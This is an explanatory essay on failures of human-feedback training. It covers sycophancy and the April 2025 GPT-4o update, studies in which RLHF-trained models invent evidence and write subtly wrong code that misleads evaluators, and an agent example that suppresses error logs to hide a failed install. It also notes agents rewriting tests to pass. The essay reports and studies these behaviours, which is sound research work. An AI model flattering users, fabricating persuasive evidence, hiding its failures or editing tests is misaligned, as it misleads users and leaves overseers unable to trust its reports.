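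The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their penalty, although they cite a 2024 study in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty also needs a detector that recognizes false claims and agreement with them. These can be hard to detect because users often imply their opinions, and a response can endorse a claim by leaving something out. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses, just as policies exploit errors in a reward model.

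### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

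The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the signals OpenAI already combined for qualities such as correctness, safety and compliance with the Model Spec. OpenAI had tested each change separately, with good results.

The combined model also did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts. In A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of its launch tests measured it. Despite the testers' concerns, the company launched the model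 because users had responded well.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to limit the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI knew directly which changes it had made, what the tests had found, what the testers had said and why it had launched, but it was less certain what had caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, and it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback had likely amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published earlier that week, had said more firmly that the company focused too much on short-term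 feedback. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The rollback could not isolate that signal's effect either, because it reversed every change at once.

The explanation is plausible because a signal that is harmless at one weight could reverse the direction of training at a higher one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal rewards correcting the user by 0.5 more than agreeing, and the thumbs signal rewards agreeing by 1 more than correcting. If the thumbs signal has 20 percent of the weight, correction leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. At 40 percent, agreement leads by 0.1.

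Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination, personality and other behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early and announce even subtle updates.

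### Users as judges of their own conversations

A thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt, whereas InstructGPT's labelers judged answers to other people's prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the prompt's writer produces more sycophancy. Either kind of rater may reward a response for being supportive, but people also tend to favour responses that match their own beliefs. When a prompt contains a misconception, the user who wrote it always holds that misconception, while an independent labeler holds it only some of the time.

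Experiments confirm that users like agreement. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed one of their own relationship problems with a chatbot. People whose chatbot affirmed their views enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the affirming one.

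A larger study in *Science*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found the same conflict between what people like and what serves them. Lee's *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026) reports that the experiments, on disputes with other people, had 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize, but they trusted the model more and wanted to use it again. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) notes that people in such experiments also rated sycophantic models as less biased. Users are therefore unlikely to report the problem.

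In response to the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. If it measured satisfaction by whether people come back, the new signal could have the same bias as the old one.

Neither experiment tests the conjecture, because neither had independent labelers judge the same responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a partial comparison. In three preference datasets, they measured how often the more agreeable response was preferred and subtracted how often the less agreeable one was. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes from the site later renamed LMArena) and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Among false claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

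In all three datasets, however, the judge acts as the user. Community Alignment's annotators started their own conversations and still showed almost no preference for agreement, so rating one's own chat does not seem enough to produce a strong bias. The datasets also differ in their instructions, participants and responses. Chatbot Arena's voters pick the answer they like, whereas Community Alignment asked people in five countries to consider responses that reflect different values.

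A direct test would show the same agreeing and correcting responses to the person who wrote the prompt and to an independent labeler, and compare their average log-odds of choosing the agreeing response. A developer deciding whose judgments to use would also have to consider that users know what they meant, while an outsider has to guess. Independent labelers would not fully solve the problem either. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the people who judged responses to misconceptions were not the users who believed them, and they still sometimes chose the agreeing response.

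### How much of it comes from preferences

Sycophancy can also arise before anyone collects preference comparisons. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. Three tests measured whether the models gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, and protected a user's self-image when giving advice.

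In all nine combinations, the supervised fine-tuning model's score was at least 92 percent of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of them, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Advice changed most during supervised fine-tuning. For one of the models, OLMo 3, the share of opinions it echoed rose by 2.2 points during preference training and by 11.7 points in a later stage that rewarded only answers a program could check.

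These results weaken the claim that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy, but the models' developers trained them on preference pairs with DPO and a related method, not with PPO and a separate reward model. The developers also took much of their supervised training data from leading commercial models, which had already gone through preference training, so some sycophancy could have entered that way. Judging by the internal activity of all three models, the preferred responses in the training data resembled sycophantic text more than the rejected ones did.

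In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of five open models. When a suggested answer came before the question, even models trained only on next-word prediction moved towards it, and they moved further when it was attributed to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. But these models mostly kept their answers when a user objected afterwards without giving a reason or an alternative. Every version with further training gave in to such objections more often than the model it came from.

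Preference training was not always the stage that made models give in to the user. In the Tülu 3 models, giving in was most common after supervised fine-tuning and less common after DPO. In OLMo 2, it increased at every stage. When the user's reply named another answer, the fully or partly trained models switched to it on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. Several switched about as readily when nearly certain as when unsure, so they were not weighing the user's opinion against their own evidence.

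Yao and colleagues also show why the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer, can mislead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion shifts the log-odds by at least the original answer's lead. If the lead is 1 and the shift is 2, the answer changes. If further training raises the lead to 5 and the shift to 3, the answer stays the same, even though the user now has more influence. Post-training made all the models more confident in their answers, right or wrong. The study covers only multiple-choice answers without reasoning, and mostly models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

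### Measurements and remedies in newer models

Developers report large improvements since GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects test results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1, according to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an assessment of the companies' statements. Each company used its own test, so the figures don't show which company's models are less sycophantic.

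Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same 3,298 prompts. The least sycophantic model agreed inappropriately in 0.18 percent of its responses, and the most sycophantic did so in 47.88 percent. The average rate was 34 percent when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14 percent when they seemed open to it. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which are all older than today's leading models.

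Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement in every model tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. This result supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, although the profiles were invented and real memories may be patchier. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that assistants sometimes leave the profile out, such as when a question calls for a factual correction.

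Replacing human labelers with an AI judge can reintroduce the bias through the judge's instructions. The same team asked a Claude model to write grading rubrics for 20 desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. Small models trained for 1,000 steps on these rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on rubrics that favoured the opposite qualities. The rate was higher for all 20 qualities, and the gap grew during training. However, the researchers had chosen these qualities because they seemed likely to cause trouble. When they picked 20 qualities at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

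For human comparisons, they recommend measuring how often labelers reward agreement with true claims and how often with false ones, then rebalancing the data before training. If most users in a dataset are right, labelers can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model to agree with users who are wrong. Yang and colleagues would start earlier, with the supervised fine-tuning demonstrations, which included some of the most sycophantic data they found.

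Instructions are the easiest remedy. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored, and the responses selected with this version were less sycophantic than those selected with the original. Lee's article on the Hall and Hart experiment also mentions a Georgia Tech simulation in which an instruction not to simply agree reduced responses that endorsed delusions by 73.8 percent. But users who prefer agreement may not want such an instruction, and a developer who judges it by their ratings may remove it.

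Any of these remedies could also make a model stubborn, so the test prompts, like those for false premises, should include cases where the user is right. They should also include both objections backed by good evidence and objections with no evidence.

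## When labelers cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one

An attentive person could catch many of the mistakes in sycophancy tests, but on harder tasks, such as checking a long program, a labeler may be unable to tell in the time available whether an answer is right. The label then records which answer looked better, and training can raise the reward by making answers more convincing without making them more correct.

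Some simple algebra shows how this works. Let c be the share of a model's answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that labelers approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then:

approval = c t + (1 − c) f

Suppose half the answers are correct, and labelers approve 90 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 65 percent. It would rise to 70 percent if the share of correct answers rose to 60 percent, or if the wrong answers became convincing enough for labelers to approve half of them. In the second case, replacing a wrong answer with a correct one would also raise the chance of approval by only 40 percentage points, down from 50. If labelers approved right and wrong answers equally often, the reward would not favour correct answers at all.

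### An experiment with real evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with PPO on two tasks with known answers, then had people judge the models' outputs from before and after training.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model chose between them and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 on average). Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could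 run their own tests. Evaluators did not know which model had produced the work, and they earned more for correct judgements.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, almost as closely as evaluators' judgements correlated with one another (0.63). Real correctness correlated with their judgements at only 0.49.

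| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. With the first reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

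The untrained model sometimes began an argument by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its logical errors were subtler. Both models invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's more persuasive. In one argument about open-access publishing, the trained model made up statistics that the evaluator then cited as a reason for agreeing.

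The trained model's wrong programs often passed all the tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried, although it passed 26.8 percent of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3 percent.

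When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, accuracy improved and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than the reinforcement learning algorithm, caused the problem.

### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the code cut each story to about 482 tokens. GPT-4o rated 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. The policy therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward models could not have recognized it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy chose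 the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

They then gave the full story to both the policy and the Chatbot Arena reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they removed the story text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

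Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, because real labelers cannot check long documents either. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen et al.'s paper never mentions this. They add that human judges in the earlier study that inspired the design also lacked the full story but had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

The replication changes the explanation for why people approved more wrong answers after training, but it does not overturn that finding, because it tested only one of the three rewards and used no human evaluators. The reading experiments show what happens when a reward contains almost no information about correctness (t and f are nearly equal), but not how often ordinary RLHF produces such a reward. The programming result is less affected, because only about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and the reward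 still depended on running the code. However, training also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. With only ten evaluators, the rise in errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

These models had about 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than today's. Even GPT-4o answers more than 90% of these reading questions correctly when it has the whole story, so a current model would give evaluators few wrong answers to approve. The problem could still arise on work that is hard for current models and their judges. A stronger model might also make its errors harder to spot, but this experiment cannot measure how much harder. The evaluators' time limit was not unusually strict, since annotators in the Skywork project spent at most 5 minutes on each pair.

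### Failures the labeler cannot see

Even unlimited time does not help a labeler who sees only part of what a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem using the example of an AI agent that installs software while the labeler sees only a log.

The agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards. In two runs, the driver installs correctly but CUDA fails to install. In run A, the log shows the error. In run B, the agent has added a command that discards error messages, so the log does not mention CUDA. Run B is worse because the user does not find out about the failure, but the labeler cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install CUDA.

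Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. A labeler who thinks the agent hid a failure with probability p values the silent log at −6p, which is better than −5 whenever p is below 5/6. At p = 1/2, the labeler values the hidden failure at −3, 2 points above the visible one, and so chooses it 88 percent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. A labeler who saw everything would choose it 27 percent of the time.

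When labelers cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, training on their choices teaches the agent to hide errors. In simulations with an artificial labeler, Lang and colleagues found that the agent stopped hiding errors when the labeler's suspicion reached exactly the level their theory predicted.

More suspicious labelers can create the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can print a long log that the labeler would rather not read. If the labeler assumes that no message means the agent skipped the work, the agent learns to print the log every time.

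Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever training on partial observations leads to the wrong policy. The proof uses an identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The policy that looks best to the labeler has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the policy that is really best, so apparent value minus true value is larger for the first policy than for the second. The labeler must therefore overestimate the first policy more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call the reduced underestimation "overjustification", because the agent sacrifices real value to make its good work visible. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always produce the same observations.

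If developers knew what the labeler believed, they could correct for it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with an early experiment where a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only moved in front of the ball, and evaluators watching a video approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A system that modeled this belief could credit the approval to grasping instead of to what the hand did.

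In the 2024 paper, this kind of correction produced the best policy in three of four toy cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. Even when labelers' beliefs are known exactly, their labels can lack some information. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so it is impossible to infer from the labels how much the labeler would mind the suppression. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to represent labelers' beliefs, but they have not tested this.

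### Mistaken beliefs about what the model can do

A labeler who sees everything a model did may still misjudge what it will do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. If the labeler watches a clip of the car driving the cliff road perfectly, the short road looks better. But a car trained on that preference may take the same road less precisely and go over the edge. The best label therefore depends on how well the car will drive once it is trained.

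For a simplified setting with error-free labels and single-step comparisons, they prove that mistaken beliefs lower the trained policy's total reward by at most:

δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the largest error in the labeler's estimate of an action's value, and γ is how much each later step counts relative to the one before it. At γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can lead to a loss of up to 10.

They also simulated an agent that crosses a grid with dangerous cliffs and makes a random move a fixed share of the time. When it moved at random half the time, its average reward was −8.45 with labels that assumed perfect control and −7.36 with labels based on its true ability. Labels based on true ability gave the best result for three of the four levels of ability tested. The exception was the agent that moved at random 10 percent of the time, which did better with labels that assumed perfect control (3.11 against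 1.47).

To test whether beliefs affect real labelers' choices, the researchers showed one group a video of a car driving well, another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence.

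Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labelers typical examples of the current policy's behaviour, including failures, before they judge. No one in the study judged a language model, but labelers could plausibly make a similar error when they do. A labeler might prefer a quick calculation to one with each step checked because both reached the right answer, even though the model will often make mistakes without the checks.

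### More time and expert labelers

Labelers with more time can do better when the evidence is in front of them. QuALITY's answer key comes from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit. But Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits, so their study cannot show how much extra time helps. Their programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

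Experts can recognize errors that other people lack the knowledge to see, but they also miss many. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They rejected 44 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the correct assessments. If letting an assessment pass counts as approval, t is 0.90 and f is 0.56, so the experts approved correct assessments only 34 percentage points more often than wrong ones. They also changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21 percent) as when it was right (17 percent). A reward model would learn from those ratings, and recognizing a problem did not necessarily affect them. The experiment did not test non-experts for comparison, so it does not show how much expertise helped.

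Experts don't have time to judge every comparison, so they are best assigned to specialized questions where a mistake would have serious consequences. Even experts cannot detect a failure that the record does not show.

### Sources and search tools

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the most detailed measurements of aids for labelers in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They asked raters to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. When confidence was 62 percent or lower, human raters decided instead.

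| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rater, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several raters | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters shown the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The raters helped because they decided only the 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure. On those, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, and unaided raters were right 71.3 percent of the time. Raters with the evidence were right about 85 percent of the time, as inferred from the 91.3 percent in the last row.

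Seeing only search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning, confidence and verdict, they relied on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made raters less accurate. Developers therefore need to keep testing an aid after they introduce it.

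This method suits factual claims that public sources can settle. It is less useful for a long argument whose individual facts are all true, or for private events that no search can find. The study's correct answers also came from human raters, though more careful ones, so errors that both groups shared would not show up.

### AI critiques

An AI system can help labelers check programs, proofs and long documents by pointing out possible errors, but the results so far are mixed. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also report that debate, in which AI models argue for opposing answers before a human judge, helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not.

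*ExCritique* (2026) tested an interactive tool that displays AI-written explanations alongside quality scores. People found more faulty explanations in a short, timed task when they used it. The tool organizes the material, but the person still judges whether each explanation is faulty.

Current models find many errors, but different models find different ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. Missed omissions are a particular concern when labelers have only a partial view, because a hidden installation failure is also an omission. A developer could give critics the full record of what the agent did, including commands missing from the labeler's log.

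Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system may have found more errors partly by flagging more things. Labelers may also believe a mistaken critique, just as they relied too much on the fact-checker's verdicts. It is safer if each critic points to a specific line or source and labelers record their own judgement before reading the critique.

### Automatic checks

When a program can verify the answer, developers can leave labelers out of that part of the reward. In the Wen study, training on full correctness improved accuracy, while training on only the two easiest tests mostly improved the programs' ability to pass simple tests. Both rewards were automatic, so the difference came from how much they checked. Automatic checks are harder to exploit when they include unusual inputs and the model cannot read or alter the tests.

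Such checks work for mathematics with a definite answer, code with thorough tests, and proofs that a computer can verify. They cannot show whether a story is good or whether advice fits someone's circumstances. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a lucky guess with invented reasoning also passes a check on the final answer. Agents that can edit files may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program.

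Checking only the answer also leaves the explanation unchecked. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for choosing the correct answer, its arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. A developer who wants both correct answers and good explanations can check the answers automatically, then ask labelers to compare explanations only among the responses that pass.

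## Comparing models on held-out prompts and with held-out labelers

Most customer requests to InstructGPT, such as those for stories and advertisements, have no answer that a program can check, so Ouyang and colleagues judged their finished models mainly by labelers' preferences. A model could do well because it had been trained on requests from the same customers or had learned the preferences of the labelers judging it, so the researchers kept some customers' requests and some labelers' judgments out of the training data.

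### How OpenAI ran the test

The test set had 3,196 prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Each customer supplied 1.81 prompts on average, so the set came from roughly 1,770 customers. The median prompt was 49 tokens long, compared with 64 for the prompts used to train the reward model.

The researchers compared fifteen models: GPT-3, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model, PPO and PPO-ptx, each in three sizes. They used the 175-billion-parameter (175B) SFT model as a baseline for the other fourteen instead of testing all 105 pairs. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred its response to the baseline's. Labelers also rated each response from 1 to 7, and these ratings largely agreed with the win rates.

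The test prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, because customers had written them for an early InstructGPT model. One of two corrections Ouyang and colleagues tried was few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before each request. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good examples and submitted their two best sets, and the team used the set that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score. Choosing among four sets is a small search compared with the effort that went into training InstructGPT, so a better set might have narrowed the gap.

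The other correction was to test the models again on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, most of which were text to continue rather than instructions. The results did not change significantly, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

### The results

These are the percentages that Ouyang and colleagues report for particular pairs of 175B models, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

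| Model | Compared with | How often labelers preferred the model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | SFT model | 29.8 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | SFT model | 26.8 ± 2% |

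The paper's best-known result is that labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. The 85 percent is for a different pair of models, and the paper gives no percentage for this one, with or without the few-shot prompt. The preference is inferred from comparisons with the SFT model, which the small InstructGPT beat more often than GPT-3 did.

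Comparing two models by their win rates against a third can be misleading. Suppose labelers rank model A first, model C second and model B last on 40 percent of prompts. On another 30 percent they rank B first, then A, then C, and on the remaining 30 percent they rank C first, then B, then A. A beats C on 70 percent of prompts and B beats C on only 30 percent, yet labelers prefer B to A on 60 percent.

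The table can be used to check how much this affects OpenAI's models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of winning add up along a chain of comparisons. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73.4 percent of the time, and the SFT model beat the FLAN model 70.2 percent of the time, so InstructGPT should have beaten the FLAN model 87 percent of the time. When the two were compared directly, it won 78 percent of the time. Against the T0 model, its predicted win rate was 88 percent and its actual rate 79 percent. Both predictions were right about which model won but overstated its win rate by about 9 points, more than the margins of error explain. The small InstructGPT's win over GPT-3 is therefore better evidence of which model labelers preferred than of how strongly they preferred it.

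### Choosing the rival

Ouyang and colleagues chose the 175B SFT model as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the group. A baseline much weaker or stronger than the models being tested is less informative, since nearly every comparison has the same outcome.

Suppose two models' scores differ by 0.5 in the Bradley–Terry model, and each is judged on 500 prompts. They win 50 and 62 percent of the time against a rival equal to the weaker one, a difference of nearly four standard errors. If the rival is instead so poor that the weaker model wins 95 percent of the time, the better one wins 97 percent, and the difference shrinks to about one and a half standard errors. The second test would probably fail to detect the gap in quality, even though it is the same size.

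Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found this pattern in practice. They had AI judges compare 22 models on 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the fixed rival, and checked the resulting rankings against a ranking based on comparisons of every possible pair. The rankings were most accurate with a middling rival and least accurate with the strongest and weakest ones. The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the others. Changing the rival affected agreement with human rankings about as much as changing the judge.

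Even with a good rival, some comparisons are uninformative, because a prompt helps distinguish two models only if they get different results against the rival. That happened 61 percent of the time with the best rival and 45 percent with o3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models directly when there are three or fewer, which takes no more judgements than using an outside rival. If a developer has one main question, such as whether reinforcement learning improved on the SFT model, comparing the two models directly is the best way to answer it.

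### New customers, new labelers and new reward models

OpenAI held out three different things, and each tests something different:

| Held out | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Whether the model does well on requests from new people | All the win rates above |
| Labelers | Whether the model suits only the people who trained it | New labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate |
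| One group of labelers in five | Whether a reward model trained on some labelers can predict others' choices | 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, against 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers in its training data |

The first group of labelers had written the demonstrations and ranked the responses that InstructGPT learned from, so they might have preferred it to GPT-3 just because it wrote the way they did. The main test therefore needed the second group, who had produced no training data. These labelers still strongly preferred every size of InstructGPT to GPT-3. They agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time, so they were not choosing at random.

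"About the same rate" is also imprecise. If each group made 500 independent comparisons and preferred InstructGPT about 85 percent of the time, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be 4.4 points, so a drop of 3 or 4 points among the new labelers could easily have gone unnoticed.

The reward model experiment measured such a drop more precisely. The researchers divided the labelers into five groups with similar amounts of data, trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with each group held out, using three random starting points. Guessing would be right half the time, and the reward models' advantage over guessing was about seven-eighths as large on new labelers as on the labelers they were trained on. An appendix to the paper appears to attach the two accuracy figures to the wrong groups. This experiment complements the other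 one, which tested the finished policy.

These results are good evidence that InstructGPT had not just learned the quirks of particular labelers. OpenAI concluded only that its models had not "solely overfit" to those labelers, and called for more work on broader groups and on prompts where people disagree.

That caution was justified because the groups had much in common. The new labelers came from the same two suppliers as the old ones, and in the reward model experiment all the labelers were on one team, with the same instructions and chat room. If the instruction to reward humility led the training labelers to favour hedging, new labelers following it would favour hedging too, and the hedging would count as a success in the test.

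Neither the original labelers nor the new ones wrote the prompts, so both groups could misread a prompt in the same way, for example by taking a request for ideas as a request for a finished text. Comparing their judgments would not reveal the mistake. A developer could look for such misreadings by having customers and labelers judge the same responses to the customers' own prompts. Some of the differences would arise because customers like responses that agree with them, but others would show where labelers had misjudged what the customer wanted.

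Recent reward models vary widely in how well they predict real users' choices. *DualEval* (2026) tested two on prompts from an online arena where people had picked the winning response. A public reward model predicted the winner for 57 percent of coding prompts, 60 percent of general prompts and 71 percent of mathematical prompts. The paper's own reward model scored 74, 74 and 88 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 69.6 percent, since responses from newer models may be harder to tell apart. But a developer cannot assume that a reward model that predicts new labelers' choices will predict users' choices equally well.

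### How the reward model shaped the competition

Ouyang and colleagues used reward model scores to choose the final SFT models, the FLAN and T0 models, and GPT-3's few-shot prompt. They had found that these scores predicted people's preferences better than the usual measure, how well a model predicts held-out demonstrations.

This probably made InstructGPT's lead look smaller. The effect is uncertain for GPT-3 and the FLAN and T0 models because the reward model was trained on responses from OpenAI's SFT and PPO models and may have scored other models' text less accurately.

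A more basic problem is that the researchers had selected all the competing models by the standard that InstructGPT was trained on. If one version of the SFT model had served users better but scored lower on that standard, they would have discarded it before any labeler compared it with InstructGPT. The test can therefore show which model best satisfies labelers, but it is poorly suited to detecting differences between what labelers and users want.

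For the final PPO models, the researchers relied on labelers' ratings instead. This avoids judging a policy by the reward it was trained to raise, but it introduces a smaller bias, because the highest measured rating probably reflects luck as well as quality. If a developer picks the better-scoring of two equally good versions and reports its winning score, that score will be too high by 0.56 standard errors on average. With seven equally good versions, the average excess is 1.35 standard errors. For a win rate of 85 percent from 500 comparisons, the excess is 0.9 percentage points with two versions and 2.2 with seven. The bias disappears if the developer tests the chosen version again on new prompts and reports that result.

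### How many comparisons are enough

The margins of error indicate how much data lies behind OpenAI's percentages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If a model wins a share p of n independent comparisons, then:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

95 percent confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

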